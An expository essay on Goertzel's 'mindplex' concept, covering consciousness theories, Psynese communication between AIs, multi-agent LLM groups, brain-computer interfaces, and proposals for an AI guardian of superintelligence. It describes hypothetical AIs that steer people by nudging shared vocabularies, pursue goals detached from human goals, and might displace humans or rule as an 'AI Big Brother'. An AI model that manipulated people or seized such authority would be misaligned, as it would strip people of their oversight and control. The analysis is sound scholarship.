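Global workspace theory, which develops Baars's theater into a theory of the brain, has no such rule. The stage becomes the workspace, a small shared memory that takes in information from some of the brain's specialized processes and broadcasts it to the rest. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers global workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, but insists that nobody knows which theory is right.

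As List points out, global workspace theory would in principle allow a group to be conscious if it had a workspace that collected and redistributed information in the right way. A person could have their own workspace and also be one of the specialists that supply information to the group's workspace. Baars describes the specialists as unconscious, but the theory doesn't seem to require this.

Rodrick Wallace's *Machine Hyperconsciousness* (2006) gives a mathematical version in which a workspace is a large cluster of linked processes that forms abruptly once the links are numerous or strong enough. An individual brain normally has one such cluster at a time, but an institution can have many, and the same process can take part in more than one at once. The exclusion rule prohibits this overlap. Wallace conjectured that engineers could build machines with overlapping workspaces too.

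Coordinating several workspaces takes time. A conscious brain shifts its focus within a few hundred milliseconds, while a small trained group, such as a team of firefighters, may need from a few seconds to an hour. Wallace guesses that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of people or workspaces to coordinate. Information can also become distorted as it passes between workspaces. He thinks that law, custom and tradition limit such errors in human institutions, and that a machine would need something equivalent. In a mindplex, these errors would most obviously arise in communication between the members and the whole.

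Wallace's workspaces, however, lie side by side within one institution, so his model does not directly describe a person's theater inside a group's. It is also a model of cognition, not of experience. List repeats Chalmers's objection that global workspace theory does not explain why information in the workspace is felt rather than merely available for use. The theory accounts for both theaters in a mindplex, but whether it implies that the whole has experiences depends on whether one accepts it as a theory of experience.

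### Joined brains and divided brains

In a few medical cases, it is hard to say how many minds there are. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are craniopagus twins, meaning they are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the deep brain structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Relatives and doctors have reported that one twin can sense a touch on the other and can tell what the other is looking at while her own eyes are covered. Most of this evidence comes from observation and informal tests rather than controlled experiments.

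The twins still have different personalities, and the people who know them treat them as two people. Their case suggests that two minds can share a good deal of sensation directly and remain two. No one has reported a joint will or point of view, so there is no sign that the sharing produces a third mind. In Goertzel's terms, the pair has strong members and tight coupling but no apparent collective level.

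When one twin feels a touch on the other's arm, it is also unclear whether they share one experience or have two similar experiences with the same cause. Schwitzgebel lists privacy, the idea that only the person who has an experience can know it directly, among the features that consciousness may or may not require. If consciousness does require privacy, there must be two experiences.

Split-brain patients present the opposite problem. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the fibers between the two halves of the brain. In the classic experiments, a patient who saw a word flashed on the left side of a screen would say that nothing was there, while the left hand picked out the object the word named. Tononi and Koch take it as known that such patients have two minds. But in 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could indicate whether and where a shape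 had appeared anywhere in view, by speech or with either hand. The patients could not compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not.

The dispute is about whether there are two minds or one. A defender of mindplexes could propose a third reading, in which each half has a mind and so does the whole person. Nobody has found a test that would distinguish this reading from the other two.

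The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues in *Combining Minds* (2019) that a conscious subject can consist of other conscious subjects. The traditional objection comes from William James, who imagined twelve men each thinking of one word of a sentence and concluded that there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence. Roelofs answers, roughly, that a whole can have an experience because a part of it does, just as you touch a table because your finger does. On this view, James's twelve men don't form a consciousness of the whole sentence because their thoughts aren't related in the right way.

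If this is correct, nested minds are possible. But a group that merely has its members' experiences might have no thoughts of its own, and it would not meet Goertzel's condition that the collective level have a focus and a will.

Montes and Goertzel draw on accounts of non-ordinary consciousness, such as feeling fused with other people. They propose that the theaters of a global brain would correspond to basic features of consciousness, and even of reality, that these states reveal. They therefore recommend building mindplexes whose architecture reflects the nature of mind, while also working on ethics and the AI's values. They also recommend running AI on distributed ledgers such as blockchains to help develop a global brain.

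A feeling of fusion is weak evidence for a joint mind. If two people each feel that they have become one, there are still two feelings. List similarly distinguishes the sense of unity that members of ordinary groups feel from anything the group itself might feel. We may learn from reports of fusion what it would feel like to be a member of a mindplex. To show that the whole had its own theater of consciousness, one would need evidence from how the group behaves, such as a common focus that directed all its members at once.

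### Where the safety argument needs experience

Goertzel's safety claim mostly requires the whole to have functional properties. It must have goals, act on them, and change them when its human members object, and a company can do all three without feeling anything. For everyone to work on a new danger at the same time, the whole also needs a theater, but only in the functional sense.

If the safety argument relies on shared feeling, the joint mind must be conscious. For instance, it might be supposed to protect people because their pain is also its own. Information about their pain would not be enough, since a government can know the unemployment rate without suffering. But under integrated information theory this protection would fail, because if the joint mind felt anything, the people in it would no longer feel anything themselves.

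A group with no conscious experience would be easier to govern. List and Pettit hold that group agents should be responsible for what they do but should have only rights that benefit individuals and be under especially strict control. List thinks their lack of conscious experience supports this view. If a group could suffer, its members might wrong it by overruling it or shutting it down, and it would have interests to weigh against theirs.

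The members' own experience must be preserved, because the arrangement is meant to keep them safe. In the table row where the friends score 10 and the group scores 12, the friends could still speak, vote and correct the AI, so the arrangement would pass every functional test of human control. But if the exclusion rule is true, the friends would have no experience of their own and could not benefit from that control. In that case, designers would have to keep the coupling loose enough for each member to score higher than the whole, but they have no way to measure either score.

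## How Goertzel thought a mindplex could form

Minds can couple more tightly when they can communicate more, and both routes to a mindplex that Goertzel described in 2003 rely on communication. In one, AI systems form a mindplex among themselves by exchanging thoughts more fully than people can. In the other, the members are people, and the AI system that handles their communication provides the mind of the group as a whole. He thought the two kinds of mindplex could coexist or fuse.

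For both routes, Goertzel assumed that computers and communication technology would keep getting exponentially cheaper and more powerful for at least another century. He expected this to produce both AGI and hardware that connects human thinking directly to computers. He admitted that listing possible futures was easy but estimating their probabilities was extremely difficult.

### Why one AI cannot simply send another a thought

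Goertzel had in mind AI systems called Novamentes, separate instances of his own AGI design. A Novamente stores its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, which he calls Atoms. A link from "cat" to "animal" records that cats are animals, along with a probability and a measure of the evidence for it. In practice, most nodes would not match any English word, and a large, fuzzy cluster of them might make up the idea of a cat.

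A program that stores thoughts in this form could send a piece of its network directly to another program, whereas a person has to put a thought into words that the listener may misunderstand. Such programs therefore seem not to need language, but a piece of network sent by itself may lose much of its meaning, because a node's meaning consists largely of its links to other nodes, whose meanings consist of further links.

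Suppose each node has links to twenty others. To explain one node, the sender has to include those twenty, then the nodes they link to, up to 400, and after five steps up to 3.2 million. In a densely connected network, this continues until the sender has transmitted a copy of its whole mind. Goertzel pointed out that even if privacy didn't matter, having to process a whole mind with every remark would be a severe load.

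The receiver cannot fill the gaps from its own network, because no two Novamentes would have the same network. Goertzel held that software alone cannot produce a mind and that each Novamente would have to learn to think by interacting with people and data. His team had made a tool for this called ShapeWorld, a drawing panel on which a teacher and a Novamente draw shapes and talk about them, so that the system can learn basic concepts such as "big", "very" and "you". Two Novamentes with different teachers would probably form different links around "big".

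### A shared vocabulary

Goertzel's solution was Psynese, a kind of language for Novamentes. Each community has a standard vocabulary, made of Atoms that approximate the most important ones in its members' minds. The vocabulary is stored on a server, a special Novamente that supplies the other Novamentes with information and mediates their communication. A sender can explain a thought just by linking it to standard Atoms. The receiver may already know those Atoms, and may even have thought about how they differ from its own concepts.

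In Goertzel's example, one Novamente tells another that the people of a certain country are crazy. The simplest message is a single link between two standard Atoms, one for the nationality and one for "crazy", each tagged with the vocabulary it comes from. The link represents the nationality as, with some probability, a case of "crazy".

If the standard meaning of "crazy" differs from what the sender means, the sender can search other vocabularies for a better match. If it finds one, it sends the same link with a different tag on "crazy". The receiver then has to know two vocabularies instead of one.

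If no vocabulary has a suitable "crazy", the sender can use its own and explain it. It sends the link with its private "crazy", plus further links that describe crazy things as interesting, unusual and dangerous, all in the standard sense. If the standard "dangerous" is wrong too, the sender can take that word from another vocabulary or define it in the same way. The sender could keep explaining for a long time, but at some point it accepts that the standard meanings are close enough. With twenty links per node, sending a thought explained one level deep takes about twenty links instead of millions.

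Psynese needs little grammar, because grammar mainly serves to put a network of ideas into a linear sequence of words. It also doesn't need words like "this" and "it", since a message can point directly to the Atom it concerns. Goertzel expected much less ambiguity than in human language, because resolving it would take so little effort. In *Communication Between Artificial Minds*, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) consider the sentence "the accountant cooked the books", in which "cooked" and "books" both have unusual senses. They say that adding a link to "accounting" would be enough to retrieve the right nodes from the vocabulary.

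Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that each system would learn many new concepts from its own experience, and that these might have no compact translation into shared symbols. Psynese would therefore work worst for the ideas most worth sending, the ones the receiver doesn't yet have. Goertzel thought the members could partly overcome this by learning to translate between their private languages and the public one.

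### Giving the server a mind

Novamentes that understood each other perfectly might still be only a society, like the friends with brain chips, and not a mindplex. Goertzel thought a community of Novamentes might develop a collective mind spontaneously, but that nobody knew enough about their behavior to say. He preferred to design one in by giving the vocabulary server, otherwise a fairly passive store of definitions, a complete Novamente mind with its own theater of consciousness, feelings, goals and motivations.

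He chose the server because the members cannot exchange complex thoughts without its vocabulary. He also expected them to think in Psynese at least as much as people think in language, so their private reasoning would depend on the server too. Since its mind would be roughly an average of theirs, he regarded it as in a sense the community's own. Whatever it did with their combined thoughts would return to them through the vocabulary.

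An example with invented numbers shows what the server's goals add. It uses a simpler average than the one Goertzel had in mind. Three members put the probability that a crazy thing is dangerous at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A passive server publishes the average, 0.5, as the standard meaning. Suppose that using the standard term moves each member's estimate a tenth of the way toward that average. The estimates become 0.23, 0.41 and 0.86, which are slightly closer together but still average 0.5.

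If the server has a goal, such as making the community more cautious, it can publish 0.6 instead. The members then move to 0.24, 0.42 and 0.87, and their average rises to 0.51. If the server keeps publishing 0.6, the average reaches about 0.57 after ten rounds and continues toward 0.6. The server has steered the whole community in small steps without giving any member an order, which a passive vocabulary could not do.

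In both versions the members also grow more alike, unless they keep learning different things from the outside world. This is a problem for a mindplex, whose members must remain independent minds.

A member who disagreed with the server's direction could use another vocabulary, as the sender did with "crazy", if the receiver knew it. Goertzel's scheme allows for several servers, but he did not say how many a community would have or what would happen if their goals conflicted. Having only one would fit poorly with his other views, because a server that shaped everybody's language would be a center of control even if nobody owned it. In an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalled deciding, as soon as the Web appeared, that AI should run on machines all over the world that coordinate with no central owner or controller.

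### People as the members

When people are the members, an AI system that mediates their communication takes the server's place. This mediating AI would develop together with the global computer network, for which Goertzel distinguished three phases:

- **Phase 1:** Computers and networks improve communication between people. Goertzel placed the world of 2003 here and thought that people could share ideas and feelings far more richly without any change in the basic arrangement.
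- **Phase 2:** The Internet becomes intelligent. Through some mixture of engineering and self-organization, computer systems form a coherent mind of their own, or several.
- **Phase 3:** The Singularity arrives and changes the nature of intelligence itself. Our present psychology would then be as irrelevant as a goose's mind is to modern society.

Goertzel suggested that one could recognize Phase 2 by the need to refer to the whole Internet when explaining any part of it. In Phase 1, the best way to explain what happens on the Internet is to describe its parts, such as particular websites, e-mail viruses and shopping programs. He expected the change to come largely from AI programs acting for websites, users, companies and governments. These programs would interact so intensively that they would form something halfway between a society and a single mind.

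In the network Goertzel described, people would use computers of every age and power. Some of these machines would do part of the network's thinking, and others would only give access to it. Commercial servers would process payments and keep track of stock. Clusters of AI servers would supply the intelligence, assigning problems to smaller machines and advising the commercial servers in real time. Each cluster would be a mind, and in many cases a mindplex, which is how the two routes could merge.

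Goertzel then restated the first two phases, using the community of Novamentes as a metaphor. The restatement is on a page in the document archive epstein-data, from the end of a chapter about biasing AGI toward friendliness. He called Phase 1 a "proto-mindplex", in which AI systems improve databases, guide search results, forward e-mails and suggest mailing lists. In Phase 2, the mindplex proper, AGI systems write their own documents and edit people's. They also send and receive e-mail, set up mailing lists and post to them, and create databases and teach people how to use them.

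In Phase 1, the AI mostly directs what people say to each other, and in Phase 2 it also does much of the talking. Its goals also seem to become less tied to human goals. The Phase 1 systems have their own goals, but these are guided by human goals, statements and actions. In Phase 2, the mediating AI's theater of consciousness contains ideas that individual people built, or ideas that emerge from these. Motivated by its own goals, the AI then conceives ideas that guide people's thoughts and actions. The description of this phase does not repeat that human goals guide the AI's goals.

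For example, suppose several hundred hospital pharmacists each notice that a few patients on a certain drug sleep badly, but none of them thinks much of it. The mediating AI, which handles their mail, sees the pattern, sets up a mailing list for them, drafts a summary and names the effect. The name is entered in the database they all use, and pharmacists everywhere start looking for the effect. People supplied all the observations, but the idea took shape in the mediator's mind and now guides what the pharmacists do. A mediator that gave more weight to drug costs than to sleep might have picked out a different pattern.

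Goertzel stressed that the mediating AI would not force anyone to do anything. He imagined it nudging people much as the servers nudge the Novamentes. But he admitted that anyone who wants to communicate through the same databases, mailing lists and evolving vocabularies as other people will have to use the mediating AI's products, and therefore take part in its patterns and activities. People could opt out only by losing touch with everyone else, which affects how much power they would keep.

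People would be much more loosely coupled than Novamentes, since they would still put their thoughts into words, which the mediator would have to interpret. Goertzel thought brain-computer interfaces might eventually let people send thoughts and images to computers and receive them back. Human communication might then become more like Psynese, and the mediating AI more like a vocabulary server.

### How much of this exists

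In 2012, nine years after the article on mindplexes, Goertzel and Pitt described Psynese as a design that had not been implemented. OpenCog, Novamente's successor, was still mostly a non-distributed application, so the community that was supposed to use Psynese did not exist either. The decisive step in forming a mindplex of AI systems, giving the vocabulary server a mind, was untested because there was no such server. Goertzel and Pitt also wondered whether a version of OpenCog spread over many machines would be a community at all, since the difference between one instance and many might lose its meaning.

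Goertzel later moved to a new version of the software, Hyperon. His *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes Hyperon's knowledge store as distributed over many machines and, in some deployments, decentralized. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents a 2012 plan for a mind called CogPrime as the project's historical default and says the plan still applies perfectly well. It is unclear whether anyone has implemented Psynese for Hyperon.

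Programs that work on the same network of nodes in a distributed store could have less need for Psynese, because they have nothing to translate. But they would resemble the processes of one mind more than a community of minds. Psynese is useful only between minds that have private thoughts, and the members of a mindplex must have them.

### Groups of AI agents in 2026

By 2026, groups of AI agents were coordinating their work by sending each other messages. Many of these agents run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and they often write to each other in ordinary language. Psynese was supposed to replace this kind of message, a string of words that the receiver has to interpret. But agents that run on the same model already have something like a shared vocabulary. They have the same learned associations, so "crazy" means nearly the same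 thing to both sender and receiver, and a short message can convey a lot.

Agents can exchange enough information to meet Goertzel's condition on coupling, but it is less clear that each is a separate mind. Agents built on the same model differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have read during the current task. Goertzel and Pitt's doubt about OpenCog applies to them too, because such a group may be closer to one system working in many places than to a community.

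Such a group also probably lacks a mind of its own. A message board that all the agents can read resembles the vocabulary server before it gets a mind, since it only holds what the members put there. An urgent message might pull every agent away from its task and give the group a common focus for a while, but each agent would still make its own decision to respond.

A coordinating agent resembles the active server more closely. It reads the other agents' reports and writes their instructions, so it draws its material from the members and passes its own ideas back to them. However, a coordinator that assigns every task does far more than nudge the members. Groups of agents therefore tend to lack a mind of the whole when they are loosely organized and independent members when they are tightly organized. A group could in principle avoid both problems, but exchanging messages, even many of them,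 is not enough to show that it has.

The route through people has come further in one respect, since AI services now do much of what Goertzel listed for Phase 2, such as drafting documents, editing people's writing and teaching them to use software. But they mostly work on request and for one user at a time, whereas a mediating AI would bring many people's ideas into a single focus and pursue its own goals. Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, expects the global brain networks that people are joining to evolve goals and behave like agents. Goertzel wanted to ensure that Phase 2 systems had generally positive goals, but goals could emerge in the networks Schneider describes without anyone choosing them.

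## How closely people and machines can be joined today

Goertzel hoped that brain-computer interfaces would one day couple people more tightly. Some paralyzed people now use such interfaces daily. The interfaces are one of several ways to join a person's thinking to a machine's.

### Five degrees of merging

The table orders degrees of partial merging by how directly people and machines exchange information. The last column shows which of Goertzel's 2003 conditions each degree would help to meet.

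| Degree | From person to machine | From machine to person | What it would add to a mindplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | Typed or spoken commands | Results on a screen | No coupling to speak of, but the person keeps full control |
| Standing assistant that remembers its user | Words, plus a growing record of past requests and habits | Answers fitted to that person | Closer coupling, and a machine that might become a member itself |
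| Interface that reads the brain | Neural activity, which software turns into words or movements | Results, through the eyes and ears | Coupling without muscles, in one direction |
| Interface that also writes to the brain | The same | Sensations, produced by stimulating neurons | Coupling in both directions, and perhaps a shared focus of attention |
| Replacement of brain tissue, or uploading | Eventually everything, as the person comes to run on a machine | Eventually everything | Coupling as tight as between programs, if the person survives as a mind |

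An assistant with memory can understand short messages because it shares context with its user, much as Psynese was meant to let Novamentes do with each other. If it already knows who "Anna" is and how its user likes reports written, a five-word request can replace the long explanation a stranger would need. This form of merging is easy to overlook because it needs no new hardware.

Nobody has tried the last degree, uploading, and people disagree about whether it would preserve the person. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil regards merging as another way people expand their thinking, and says such expansion defines human beings. Susan Schneider warns in the same article that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you, and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. If she is right, uploading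 would join the members of a mindplex very closely but eliminate the human ones.

### Reading from the brain

The longest record of a speech implant in daily use comes from a man with ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed him for almost two years in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. He was 45 when surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. By then he could communicate only through trained interpreters or a head-operated mouse, at six or seven words per minute.

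One man uses software that estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modeled on his own can read them aloud. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job, producing about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. By his own rating, 53% of the sentences were exactly right at once, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right.

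The study has only one participant. Wires run through his skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system.

The language model is relevant to joined minds because it supplies part of what the man says. One sentence he rated "mostly correct" was about somebody creating a video game for killer whales. He can fix such errors on the screen. But if he misses a plausible wrong guess, other people will hear something the software composed and take it for his opinion.

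Accuracy has improved more than speed since 2023. The table uses results from Card and colleagues, two reviews (*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*) and a typing experiment.

| Year | What the person does | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
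| 2023 | Tries to speak | 1,024 words | 78 | 25.5% |
| 2023 | Tries to speak | 125,000 words | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2026 | Tries to speak aloud, copying sentences | 125,000 words | 31 | Under 1% |
| 2026 | Mouths words silently, copying sentences | 125,000 words | 50 | 3.5% |
| 2026 | Tries to move fingers, as if on a keyboard | Typed letter by letter | 22 | 1.6% |

Each row comes from one person, so some of the differences between rows are due to differences between people. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, do not pool such scores for this reason. A newer type of speech decoder produces a voice while the person is still trying to talk, with a delay of about a second. It reaches 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Natural conversation runs at 160 words per minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces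 for Motor Impairment*.

In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two paralyzed people tried to move their fingers as though typing, and software identified the keys they meant. According to Nature Asia, the faster participant reached 81% of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone, while the other typed less than half as many characters per minute.

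Over months, person and machine adapt to each other. The faster typist started at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the decoder's design stayed the same throughout, with daily recalibration only to compensate for drifting signals, so he seems to have learned to use it better. In Card's study, the software also kept retraining itself on the man's speech.

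All these devices read attempts to move the mouth or fingers rather than thoughts. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex* (2025), Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralyzed people only imagined saying, with about a quarter of the words wrong at best. They also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the person thought of a password. The friends with brain chips that Goertzel describes would need a similar safeguard.

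### Patients and companies

In October 2026, Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* reported that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, accounts for more than 30 of them by its own later count. Seven of Neuralink's patients are in Britain, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

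In November, US regulators allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the stage meant to produce the evidence for approval (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant remains experimental, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Neuralink claims higher speeds than the published papers report. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), a compilation of company statements, gives a typing speed of up to 40 words per minute. In October the company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. A report in Kannada by ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked this comparison. The man in Card's study reached 2.9 bits per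 second, though his electrodes were placed for speech.

Neuralink's competitors make different trade-offs. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a coarser signal. Paradromics puts electrodes into the brain, as Neuralink does, and is focusing on speech. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backs, has raised $252 million to work with ultrasound, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the method may suit slow signals better than quick ones. Merge Labs has not said publicly what its interface will be for.

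### Writing to the brain

Writing information into the brain lags far behind reading it out. Speech implants send nothing back to the brain, so their users learn what the machine has understood by looking at a screen or listening. Devices that stimulate the brain mostly deliver treatment, as in deep brain stimulation for tremor, or simple sensations. Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues (2026), in *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, restored both abilities in one person with complete tetraplegia. Information passed both ways, but the person received only a sense of touch.

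*Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans* (Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020) describes perhaps the closest anyone has come to writing text into the brain. The researchers stimulated points on the surface of the visual cortex one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants recognized up to 86 shapes per minute from a small set. Even if every shape were a letter, that would be about 17 words per minute, far slower than sighted people read.

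Neuralink plans a visual implant called Blindsight. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported in January that the company was ready to start human trials once regulators agreed, and that Musk compared the first images to early Atari graphics. At the end of October, Neuralink's trials page listed two open studies, one on controlling devices and one on communication.

Some brain stimulation affects processes closer to thought, such as memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the same region with patterns based on each patient's own successful trials, and recall improved by roughly a third. The device helped patients store what they had seen but put no new content into their minds, and no published device can yet give a person a fact or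 an intention.

### Linking one brain to another

In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues tried to join three people directly. The three played a game like Tetris, in which a falling block sometimes needed turning to fit a gap. Two "senders" could see the gap. The "receiver" could see only the block but had to decide whether to turn it.

Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates. Scalp electrodes could detect which light it was, because the visual cortex responds in time with the flashing. A magnetic pulse at the back of the receiver's head then made the receiver see a brief flash of light for "turn it" and no flash for "leave it". The receiver entered a decision through a similar scalp interface. The senders saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

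In a brain-to-brain experiment, five groups of two senders and one receiver got 81% of the blocks right on average, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's answers, receivers learned to trust the other sender. The experiment showed that a brain-to-brain link can carry usable information and help a receiver judge who is reliable. But each sender transmitted only one yes or no per round, more slowly than they could have by nodding. The receiver also made the decision alone, so the group had no focus or will beyond what the rules of the game gave it.

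Progress since then has come mainly from animals. In *An Optical Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2020), Lu and colleagues recorded from neurons that set a mouse's running speed and used light to drive the corresponding neurons in a second mouse, which then copied the first one's pace. They reported a transfer rate about a hundred times higher than in earlier links. The method requires genetic modification of the neurons. The second mouse also had no control over how fast it ran, so this kind of link leads away from a mindplex, whose members must keep control of themselves.

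### How fast people think

A faster interface helps only if people have more information to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that deliberate human thought runs at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Memory contests, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded give estimates of the same order of magnitude. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

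By the same count, the man in Card's study communicates at 56 × 5 ÷ 60, or about 4.7 bits per second, ignoring errors. Natural conversation runs at about 13 bits per second, so a perfect speech implant would roughly triple his rate but would not raise the rate of a person who can already talk. Zheng and Meister apply this reasoning to Musk, who wants implants to widen the channel between people and AI. They predict that with an implant he would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate for which a telephone would be enough.

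Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out most of what brains do. Walking over rough ground, for example, requires constant corrections to many muscles, and nobody chooses these one by one. Zheng and Meister can accept this because they distinguish a fast "outer brain", which handles sensation and movement, from a slow "inner brain", which makes choices, so the disagreement is largely about what to count.

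A second doubt, more important for mindplexes, is that the method counts only choices that show up in behavior. A person typing a sentence may also have in mind a picture, a worry and two rejected phrasings, none of which they type. Goertzel hoped people would send each other thoughts and images of this kind. Zheng and Meister's tasks don't measure them, but nobody has shown that an interface could extract them or that another brain could make sense of them.

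Even with a much faster link between brain and machine, conscious attention, which Baars compares to a spotlight, would still examine what arrives at about 10 bits per second. A person would need nine days to examine a megabyte at that rate, while two programs can exchange a megabyte in well under a second. A link that bypassed deliberate thought might carry far more, but its contents would affect people before they had a chance to consider them. A mindplex of people therefore seems to face a choice between slow links that its members can supervise and fast links that they can't.

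### Are chatbot users already partly merged?

Some think that people and machines can merge without a physical connection. Altman argued in *The Merge* (2017) that the merge had already begun, since phones direct what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines control what we think. He thought it could continue through electrodes in the brain or through close friendship with a chatbot. He considered merging humanity's best hope, because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, whereas members of one team can care about each other. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes his description of the alternative to merging, in which people serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away.

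Altman's examples describe technology controlling people, so they would fit an early version of the Borg better than a mindplex, in which neither the individual nor the collective level may dominate.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that another visitor would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the job of memory, provided that he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this argument to chatbots. He thinks people have always been hybrids of brain, body and tools, and that they now need to learn when to trust the new tools.

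In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) want researchers to treat AI as a component of the user's own cognition. They reject the idea that safety comes from constraining AI as something external, and propose co-regulation instead, in which person and AI have complementary jobs and keep each other in check. They argue that AI shapes what people notice before conscious thought starts, and that ordinary human oversight cannot reach that level.

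They also list risks, including the loss of skills and "cognitive surrender", in which people hand their judgment to a machine without thinking about it. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own but proposes two ways to measure how tightly a person and an AI are joined. The first is how well one's decisions predict the other's, and the second is how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. The first would give a high score even to a person who copies everything the AI suggests, so a measure of healthy merging would need both.

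Critics of the extended mind, notably the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, object that interacting with something does not make it part of you. A gardener depends on the weather, but the weather is not part of the gardener's mind. Chatbots also differ from Otto's notebook. Otto wrote each entry himself and endorsed it at the time, whereas a chatbot produces statements its user has never seen before, and a company can change the model overnight.

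Even if Clark is right, his argument supports a different kind of union from a mindplex, which needs at least two minds besides the mind of the whole. If the chatbot is part of my mind, we form only one mind. If it has a mind of its own, it could be a fellow member of a mindplex, but then the notebook argument no longer shows that I have merged with it.

### The distance to a mindplex

The closest combination of person and machine so far may be one that Neuralink engineers built at a patient's home in 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes how a man who has lost his speech thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent running on Musk's model Grok carries it out on his computer. The system connects a brain-reading interface to an assistant that acts by itself. The man still sets every goal and learns the result through his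 eyes and ears, so he is using the agent as a very good tool.

Measured against the 2003 definition, arrangements like this keep the human member's awareness and control intact, which matters. The human and machine are joined about as closely as two people in a slow conversation. They do not form a whole with its own focus and will, and better electrodes would not create one, just as brain chips did not give Goertzel's group of friends a common will. Yang and colleagues sketch a path from decoding commands to "bidirectional cognitive exchange", but they present this as a future possibility, and several of them work for Uploading Inc.

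Joining people through a mediating AI looks much closer to achievable, because they would communicate in words and need no surgery. But people would exchange perhaps 10 bits per second with the system, while its AI parts would exchange millions, and this imbalance could affect how much say people have in its decisions.

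## A mindplex as guardian of the passage to superintelligence

The machines in a mindplex would exchange information far faster than its people, so it matters a great deal what powers the mindplex has. In his 2004 essay, Goertzel considered giving a mindplex authority over the human race. The mindplex would keep order while people and machines worked out whether to build a superintelligence and how to do so safely.

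The essay is about the Transcension, his term for the point at which technology fundamentally changes the nature of life and mind. The Singularity would be a sudden Transcension, but a slow one would raise most of the same problems.

### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel saw two strong options, which he nicknamed "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The Buddha is an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is vastly superintelligent. It follows a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, maximizing happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

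The values correct one another's faults. An AI that maximized only happiness might turn the universe into endless pleasure, with no minds left to do anything else. Requiring growth as well prevents this, but the AI might still replace human beings because they are far from maximally happy. Valuing choice gives it a reason to let people stay as they are, even if they prefer to be unhappy or to stagnate.

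This protection is incomplete because, when two beings want incompatible things, the principle favors the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. A superintelligence that wanted the matter and energy people live on could probably show that it would produce more of both. Goertzel expected it to give some weight to what people want, but he doubted anyone could guarantee that humans could keep living on Earth as they do now.

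Big Brother is a ruling AI whose main goal is stability. It would keep the peace, make people prosperous and stop anyone from creating dangerously advanced technology.

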